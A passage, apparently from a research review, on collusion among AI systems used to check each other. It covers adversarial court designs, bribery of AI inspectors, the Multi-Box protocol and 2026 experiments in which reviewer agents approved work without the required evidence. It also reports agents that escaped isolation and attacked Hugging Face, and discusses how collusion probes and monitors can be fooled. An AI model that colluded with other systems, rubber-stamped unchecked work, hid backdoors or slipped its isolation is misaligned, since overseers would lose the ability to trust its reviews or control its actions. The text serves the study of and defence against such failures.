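|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Three AIs and a Judge |
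| The plan can survive a defector | A single defector ruins the plan | One dissenting verdict brings in the Judge |
| Similar systems | Different histories, opposed aims | Opposed rewards, but training side by side |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Both advocates read everything the Agent produces |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | One-off decisions that are hard to observe | A long series of cases in training |
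| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it | Both advocates see the same inputs and outputs |

The design does well only in the second row. A Police that breaks an agreement to stay silent can expose the whole plot with one accusation, and gains a point if it wins. Adding more inspectors would make such an accusation more likely. Suppose a plot needs every inspector to stay silent, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 90% with one inspector, 12% with 20, and 0.5% with 50.

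More inspectors also make bribery harder, because each gets a smaller share. If 50 inspectors had to divide the paperclip AI's half of the universe, each would get 1%. At a 10% chance of success, that share is worth 0.1%, a tenth of the reward for reporting in the earlier example. Collusion would be worthwhile only if the odds were much better or the rewards for honesty much less attractive.

Drexler thinks developers will want most of these conditions anyway. Competing systems give better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a model that does not change from one question to the next gives more stable results. Telling a system only what it needs for its task is also natural. He would organise large projects similarly. Some models would compete to propose and criticise plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other AIs. Specialised agents would carry out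 the steps, and further systems would monitor budgets and milestones and report to people. No component would need to understand the whole project or have goals that outlast its own part in it.

Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. Developers like critics and competing proposals, but a coding agent is more useful if it remembers the project and can look things up on the internet. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they may be less diverse than they appear. Developers might accept the loss of convenience if they took collusion seriously, but otherwise they would probably leave out the safeguards that slowed the work down.

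Isolation also has two gaps that can't be closed completely. First, the checker has to read the work it is checking, so the designer can always put a message there. Second, ending a system's run and erasing its memory stops it from collecting a reward later. This deters a system whose goal is its own future reward much better than one whose goal is a state of the world, such as more paperclips, which others can bring about after the run ends.

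### Copies

Checks and balances work among people partly because nobody can achieve much alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. An AI that could copy itself might not need allies, and the copies would start with the same aims. If the Police and the Defence were copies of a model with a hidden goal, they could collude without having to negotiate. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any number of copies as one AI if they work towards the same end. The calculation with 50 inspectors fails if the inspectors are copies that all report or all stay silent, because corrupting 50 is then no harder than corrupting one.

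Copies might also coordinate without communicating. Each can usually predict what the other will do by working out what it would do in the other's position. If the Police concludes that letting a back door through would serve its hidden goal, it can expect the Defence to reach the same conclusion. This is a drawback of using one model on both sides, which Michael and colleagues recommend for fairness and the DeepMind team did in its training experiment.

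Isolation somewhat limits collusion even between copies of the same model. Isolated copies can still follow a rule that each works out independently, but one cannot tell the other about something that only it has seen. That helps little in the four-role design, where both see the same material. Copies may also come to differ if they keep learning from different experiences. More importantly, the danger depends on the model having a hidden goal. Two copies of a model without one should argue for whichever side the developer rewards.

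### Bribing the Police

Economists have studied a more ordinary form of collusion, in which a worker bribes a supervisor. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions within an organisation can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and the information they pass on. In his model, published in a journal in 1986, an owner relies on a supervisor for evidence about a worker, and the worker may pay the supervisor to suppress it. To prevent this, the owner has to make reporting worth more to the supervisor than any bribe the worker can offer.

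We can apply this condition to the Police using the earlier figures. An Agent that misbehaves gains 1 point if it goes unpunished and loses 9 if it is convicted, so a conviction leaves it 10 points worse off than going unpunished. The Judge convicts 90% of the guilty, so an accusation lowers a guilty Agent's score by 9 points on average. The Agent should therefore be willing to give up to 9 points for the Police's silence. If each point the Agent gives up is worth one point to the Police, the Police must earn more than 9 points on average for accusing a guilty Agent.

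The developer cannot raise the reward for a conviction alone, because with this Judge the Police will accuse everybody unless the penalty for a failed accusation is at least a quarter of that reward. Meeting both conditions requires a reward of about 10.3 points and a penalty of about 2.6. If the fine for misconduct rises from 9 to 99, the necessary reward rises to about 103. Severe punishment can reduce the number of inspections needed, but it also gives the Agent more reason to corrupt the Police.

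Even with rewards this large, the Agent may be able to offer the Police something better. It cannot hand over its points, but it could commit obvious petty offences that the Police can easily prove, in return for silence about a hidden back door. The Police would collect its rewards and build an impressive record of convictions, while the Agent would lose a few points and get the back door it wanted. If the Agent offers the Police half the universe, the developer may not control anything valuable enough to match it.

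Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to the case where a worker pays the supervisor not to look for evidence. The supervisor then has nothing to suppress and can truthfully report that it found nothing. They show that the owner can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. Otherwise, the owner has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and its pay for an empty one.

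This conflicts with the advice of Bova and colleagues, who would pay auditors for deterring misconduct even when they find none. A Police that earns nearly as much for an empty report as for a conviction needs only a small bribe to stop looking. Their rule of taking back the payment after a miss would resolve the conflict only if the developer can discover the miss some other way.

### The Multi-Box protocol

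*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes isolating several very different superintelligences in separate "boxes", where they cannot communicate with people or directly with one another. They can only post certain kinds of submission to a shared record. Each system modifies itself until it believes it is aligned with human values, then submits a proof of this for the others to judge. The systems also vote on requests for self-modification and on reports that a submission contains a hidden message. No system sees how the others voted.

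Correct verdicts raise a system's reputation and wrong ones lower it. A system leaves its box only if its own reputation is high and several other systems with high reputations have accepted its proof. Every system therefore acts as Agent, Police and Judge. Negozio keeps people out of the decisions because they might be unable to follow the proofs and because a superintelligence could deceive them.

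The protocol lets the "consistent group", the largest set of systems that agree with one another often enough, decide which verdicts are correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree, while liars have to guess.

Suppose each honest system is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them will agree on 82% of cases, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. The proof assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. With ten systems, Negozio's formula implies that about 200 cases are enough to identify the honest ones with 99% probability.

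The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about dishonest systems, which looks doubtful. The students have to guess because no tyre is a more obvious choice than another. But Negozio supposes that the systems all want to leave their boxes, so "accept every proof" is an obvious rule that each could adopt without communicating. If six of the ten did so, they would always agree with one another and form the largest consistent group, so the protocol would treat their verdicts as the truth. The four honest systems would lose reputation for rejecting bad proofs. A more careful liar could vote honestly for years and lie only about the one proof it cared about, which would hardly change its rate of agreement.

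The protocol's treatment of hidden messages has a similar weakness. It deletes any system caught sending one and gives the system that reported it an extremely large gain in reputation. Negozio argues that an undetected message is harmless because nobody has received it, but the intended reader might notice the message and not report it. By Tirole's condition, it would stay silent whenever the plot offered it more than the gain in reputation.

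Negozio acknowledges several gaps. The proposal does not explain how to make the superintelligences different enough, or how to build boxes that leak no signals through sound, heat or electromagnetic radiation. Running many such systems would take enormous computing power. It would also increase the chance that at least one escapes. If each of ten boxes has an independent 1% chance of failing, for example, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. If no system can make itself aligned, the process never ends. Nobody has yet tested the protocol's assumptions, even on current AI systems. The protocol also assumes the diversity and isolation that Drexler recommends, so it does not resolve critics' doubts that developers can achieve them.

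### Where the disagreement lies

The two camps are partly discussing different levels of ability. Taking turns to concede requires only ordinary learning from rewards, and researchers have begun to look for such simple collusion in present language models. The bargain between the paperclip AI and the staples AI requires much more ability. Yudkowsky says it needs a checker that can verify another system's commitments, which rules out human-level minds. In *AGI Ruin*, he objects that schemes for playing AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can coordinate in this way, which leaves open that a court could work before then.

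Drexler does not accept that every arrangement fails once AI systems become capable enough. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence, and a more intelligent system should be better at recognising a losing strategy. He therefore hopes to use very capable but untrusted systems for safety work, for example by having some plan attacks and others look for defences. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AIs would have more to gain from colluding on this work than on any other task.

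The developer largely controls how similar the systems are, and can partly measure this by checking how often two models make the same mistakes. A weaker Police from another company may be harder to corrupt, but it may also be easier to fool.

It is much harder to find out whether the systems have goals beyond their rewards. If they don't, the remaining dangers come from the reward scheme, and a developer can reduce them with random reviews and better-designed rewards. If they do, a long record of honest verdicts is only weak reassurance, because a Police with a hidden goal could convict guilty Agents for years until staying silent in some case served that goal better than winning.

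## Collusion among language models: experiments and countermeasures

Today's language models can defeat a check without bargaining over control of the universe. In 2026, researchers had pairs of models review each other's work over many rounds, and most pairs began approving work without the evidence the rules required.

### A log that does not fit

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang introduced this experiment in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). In *PROVE* (2026), Luo, Fu and colleagues reanalysed its published records and reran the game.

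Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug, and the software logs every tool the agent uses. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rule, an agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. But a log usually runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and the five short messages each agent may send hold about 1,000 characters in total. Neither agent can send its complete log, so an agent that follows the rule must reject every time.

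An agent gains 10 points if its own verdict matches the truth and another 10 if its partner's verdict does. The model that Luo and colleagues used got about 87% of its tasks right, so an agent that accepts its partner's work without checking it earns an average of 8.7 points from its own verdict, and one that rejects it without checking earns 1.3. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct and write private notes for later.

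In these runs, every agent followed the rule in the first episode and usually learned afterward that its rejection had been wrong. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted. After one correction, 30% of the agents accepted in the next episode. Of the agents still rejecting after three corrections, 83% accepted in the next one.

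In the original study of ten models, both agents accepted in the same episode at least once in 93.6% of the ten-episode runs. The share of episodes in which both accepted was lower and varied widely. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues compared, it was 14% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, had a rate of 82%. Greater skill may make the problem worse, because the more often a partner is right, the more often an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong.

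### Collusion or lax checking

The agents did not need to coordinate to behave this way, although the researchers call it collusion. An agent's points for its own verdict depend on whether its partner's work is right, and it would do best to accept that work even if the partner rejected everything. Taking turns to concede, by contrast, benefits an agent only if its partner also concedes when its turn comes. The rule also left the agents no way to be useful reviewers, and many people in their position would have settled for a good summary.

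In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a pilot that comes closer to testing for real collusion. After each round of verdicts, an auditor asked both agents whether the complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" took 10 points from the partner. Each agent could have protected the other by lying. In pairs that had already begun approving each other's work, all 60 answers were truthful, although the agents had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work in question.

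In another setup, the partner admitted that some of its tests had failed and asked for approval as a favour. The agents accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases. When no messages got through, they accepted it in 4 of 60. They seem to have decided that a summary was good enough, without becoming willing to approve just any work or to cover for each other. The pilot used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and ten pairs of agents.

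Some agents made explicit deals. Cahyono found that the behaviour began with an agreement in 5 of 15 pairs of Gemini agents and 4 of 15 pairs of DeepSeek agents, but in none of the GPT-6-Luna pairs. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

The impossibility of following the rule does not fully explain the agents' behaviour either. When Luo and colleagues allowed messages long enough to carry the log, untrained agents delivered a complete copy only half of the time. They accepted without a complete copy in 35% of verdicts, even when copies that differed only in formatting counted as complete. The agents were also told to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so they had no permission to break it for more reward.

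"Lax checking" therefore describes most of these cases better, but that should not reassure a developer much. With the short messages, 10.5% of the untrained agents' verdicts accepted wrong work. A Police that has learned to expect good work will let bad work through whether or not it is colluding with the Agent.

The game is also a poor test of the four-role design, because both agents gain from accurate verdicts and neither gains by exposing the other. A Police agent rewarded for convictions would have much less reason to approve.

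### Why the habit outlasts the reward

Cahyono tested whether removing the rewards would stop the lax approvals, using three models on code-checking tasks in a version of the game with even less room for messages. He let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved everything they remembered, and then resumed from that same history several times, making one change each time. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 pairs per model.

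| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
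| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behaviour but was not needed to sustain it. New pairs that never received a reward never both accepted. Once the reward had stopped, an agent gained nothing by breaking the rule. One DeepSeek agent had apparently come to regard accepting as the protocol, writing in its private reasoning, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

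The penalty should have worked if the agents had simply been maximising points. If partners were right 87% of the time, accepting would lose an agent 1.3 points on average and rejecting would gain it 1.3. But the agents had only four episodes to notice this, and without an explanation they saw only a lower score. The message made a large difference to GPT-6-Luna and a small one to the others.

Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer under the same name. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, so approval was no longer mutual. But the experienced agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

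While the reward was in place, the newcomers also learned to accept. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Both DeepSeek agents did so in every run, even when both were new.

Deleting the record of past conversations from the agents' memory stopped GPT-6-Luna pairs from both accepting and lowered the rate for Gemini pairs to 45%, but it didn't change how DeepSeek pairs behaved. Deleting the private notes had little effect on any of the pairs, although agents first justify breaking the rule in those notes. The same reasoning probably survives in the explanations they give with their verdicts.

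Repairing the channel was the best remedy. Cahyono made one agent's work faulty and told the agents that complete logs could now be sent. That agent's partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with no memory of earlier episodes accepted none. A developer who finds reviewers ignoring a rule should therefore first check whether the reviewers can follow it.

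These results cover only pairs that developed the habit within ten episodes, and more careful pairs might drop it more easily. The task also matters. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped almost ended the habit, and both models in a pair accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

### Training reviewers to require evidence

Some rules are difficult to satisfy, and a developer may want reviewers to follow them anyway. Training on whether each verdict turns out to be right would teach the wrong lesson, as Luo and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose an agent without the log gains 1 point for accepting right work and loses 1 + λ points for accepting wrong work, where λ (lambda) is an extra penalty. Rejecting wrong work gains 1 point, and rejecting right work loses 1. If a share p of the work is right, accepting unseen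 work is the better choice unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

If the Agent is right 87% of the time, the extra penalty must be about 11 points, and at 99% it must be 196. The developer would have to keep raising the penalty as the Agent improved, and would need to know how often the Agent was right, which the review was supposed to establish.

PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence) instead makes the reward depend on whether an agent had evidence for its verdict. An agent that has received the log gains 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it gets 0 for rejecting the work and loses 1 for accepting it, even if the work was correct. An agent can therefore gain points only by obtaining the log and judging it correctly. An ordinary program compares the log with the messages to determine whether the agent received it.

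Luo and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 192 six-episode games. They rewarded each verdict, message and private note separately, so that an agent still got credit for a correct rejection if it gave in later. They also rewarded agents for getting their own tasks right. After four rounds of training, agents with this extra reward solved 86.7% of their tasks, while agents without it solved 80.8%.

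In ten-episode games on new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% after training. Their success at their own tasks hardly changed. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for its partner. The trained agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, and they sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule. But they followed such a note in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

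With the short messages, this makes the agents obedient but not useful, since they reject nearly everything, including the 87% of work that is right. The version with longer messages better shows how useful they are as reviewers. In that version, trained agents accepted about 92% of work once its log had arrived, the same as before training. Acceptances without the required log fell from 35% to 21% of verdicts by the lenient count.

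The method also needs a rule that a program can enforce. For example, it could teach the Police to approve code only after the tests have run, but not to judge whether a change to a test was justified. Luo and colleagues do not know whether agents trained on one rule would respect another. They also point out that the evidence must reach the reviewer through a channel the agents cannot alter.

### A private channel and an auditor

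The agents in this game became lax in their approvals without being instructed to. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies coalitions, in which some members of a team work for their own benefit at the expense of the rest. Its simulated teams assign software jobs, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. Because the researchers can calculate the value of every choice, they can measure how many more points each agent could have gained by choosing differently. If coalition members miss out on 1 point on average and the other agents on 4, the coalition has an advantage of 3.

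Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, close to what chance would give, and an AI judge found clearly more collusive language in only two. When the researchers told the agents to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 models, and the judge found clearly more collusive language in 15. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra chance to talk.

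The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only messages would flag the first group and miss the second.

They then tested an auditor on coalitions instructed to collude. The auditor, a copy of the agents' model (GPT-5.4 Mini), read the private channel and posted reports of any coordination to the team's public message board. Over 40 pairs of runs, the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1.

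The auditor did not protect agents running on the same model, but it had no stake in the outcome and no history with them. It could also read every message and had been told what to look for. Because it was instructed to flag any private division of tasks, harmful or not, it would probably interrupt a lot of legitimate teamwork in ordinary use.

In the hospital simulations, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared resources. The Police has similar power if cases reach the Judge only when the Police reports them, so a developer with limited means should audit the Police before less influential components.

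### What collusion detectors detect

An auditor that reads messages cannot find a plan that the agents never put into words. Some researchers therefore use probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. In earlier tests, including NARCBench, probes reportedly detected colluding groups almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that these probes mostly recognised that an agent had been told to collude.

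In the simulations, committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, a hidden group had instructions to push the worse option. The simulations also included agents that received the same instructions and refused them, which is important because a collusion detector should be able to tell refusers from colluders.

The usual score for such a detector is the chance that it ranks a random colluder above a random non-colluder, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe built by the NARCBench method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but its score dropped to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model had read.

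Two other testing methods can make detectors look better than they are. Some tests score a detector after the vote, when a rule that flags any vote for the worse option already scores 0.990, though it detects nothing before the vote. Others compare probes with monitors that read the conversation. Researchers credit the probes with beating these monitors, but the monitors had little to find because in 57% of the attempts no colluder had argued publicly for the worse option before the vote.

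A better probe seems possible. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each decide whether to collude, and trained a probe on the difference between those that did and those that refused. The probe scored 0.73 at distinguishing colluders from refusers with the instruction removed. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest committees, it detected 45% of collusion attempts before the vote. If one committee in a hundred were colluding, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

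Probes did much better, scoring 0.995, on agents that had acquired the collusive goal through training and had no instruction to collude. People who expect hidden goals worry most about this case, but the probes may have detected some other trace of the training. The agents in Shi's game had neither an instruction to collude nor such a goal, so a detector that passed both tests could still miss them.

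### Agents that found a way to talk

Much of the case that collusion can be prevented depends on developers keeping AI systems apart. OpenAI failed to do so during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

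Each of these agents had its own task and an automated scorer, and many of them shared an incentive to get past the scorer. OpenAI had not set them to check one another. The incident is therefore not an example of a Police protecting an Agent, and it provides little evidence about opposed rewards.

The attack weakens the case for two of the safeguards that Drexler recommends. The agents communicated through a channel that was not intended for that purpose, so a court's designers cannot assume that its members are isolated just because the design calls for it. Large numbers did not prevent cooperation either. Adding participants makes a plot harder when any one of them can ruin it, but an agent did not stop this attack by staying out of it. METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so scoring them separately did not keep them from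 working together.

### Remedies from human institutions

Governments and companies have long used remedies against price-fixing cartels and corrupt officials. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) collect these remedies in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* and suggest an AI version of each. Most of the AI versions are only proposals, but the experiments on language models allow a first assessment of several.

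| Human remedy | AI version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | A monitor reads private messages and reports to the group | Greatly reduced the advantage of coalitions instructed to collude |
| Fines | Loss of points for approval without evidence | Little effect on established habits unless explained |
| Staff rotation | New partners or wiped memories | Replacing one agent did not cure the other; wiping both memories worked reliably only once the reward had stopped |
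| Varied staff | Reviewers from different companies | Slowed the return of lax approval in some pairings |
| Leniency for informers | Reward or spare the first agent to report | Mostly proposed, with some related tests |
| Separation of roles | Different people control the agents and the monitor | Proposed |

Fines have worked on simpler programs. In a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues, described by Idowu and colleagues, pricing programs learned to keep prices high together, and a large enough penalty for above-average prices nearly eliminated this collusion. Those programs adjusted their behaviour directly in response to each reward. A language model in use is instead told that its score was lower and has to infer the reason, which may be why the explanation had such a large effect on GPT-6-Luna.

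Human agencies rotate staff so that inspectors do not become too close to the people they inspect. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating AI overseers too, and expect a steady supply of newcomers to disrupt collusion. Cahyono's results count against this where the reward still favours collusion, because the newcomers learned to collude. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in all three models once the reward had stopped, but while the reward continued, every DeepSeek pair and a few of the others resumed it. Wiped agents also lose what they have learned about the project. One compromise might be to let them remember only recent work. In a pilot with five pairs, lax approval stopped at once when the reward ended and the agents could recall only their last two episodes.

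Using different models gave limited protection against collusion. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a new one from another company while the reward continued, lax approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. It returned least often when GPT-6-Luna and Gemini worked together, in 13 of 30 runs. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others, which found that more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models in markets.

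The same runs give some indirect evidence on whether models are more lenient towards copies of themselves. The table shows how often each experienced agent accepted a newcomer's work without the log. Nobody told the agents that they had a new partner or which model it was.

| Experienced agent | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 75% | 68% | 36% |
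| DeepSeek | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Gemini | 79% | 92% | 81% |

Only GPT-6-Luna accepted work from its own model more often than work from any other. DeepSeek accepted nearly everything, and Gemini accepted DeepSeek's work most often. These results show no consistent favouritism, but Cahyono did not design the runs to measure it, and the newcomers may have differed in how well they presented their work. Using copies is also risky because they can make the same mistakes even when they are impartial, as the juries of similar models showed.

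Leniency for informers is among the most successful tools against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. The AI version would let the first agent to report a scheme keep its reward while the others lost theirs, giving each a reason to report first. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu and others, 2026) tried related incentives on AI agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. According to Luo and colleagues, its mechanism rewards reports of collusion and penalises the participants. Cahyono writes that deposits forfeited on detection reduced collusion.

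Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward. Somebody has to verify each report, which uses up the attention a court is supposed to save. Leniency also works only if an agent knows it has something to confess. An agent that sincerely believes a summary is sufficient would not come forward, although the agents in the auditor test told the truth when asked directly. A developer could try routinely asking direct questions before building a reward system for informers, but should not rely on the answers of a system that might have a hidden goal.

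Separating roles is mainly a job for the people in charge. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that trains agents to perform well should not also set the threshold at which a monitor reports collusion, because that team benefits when the monitor does not report it. In the four-role design, whoever is responsible for the Agent's results would therefore not choose the Police, set its rewards or decide how long it remembers.
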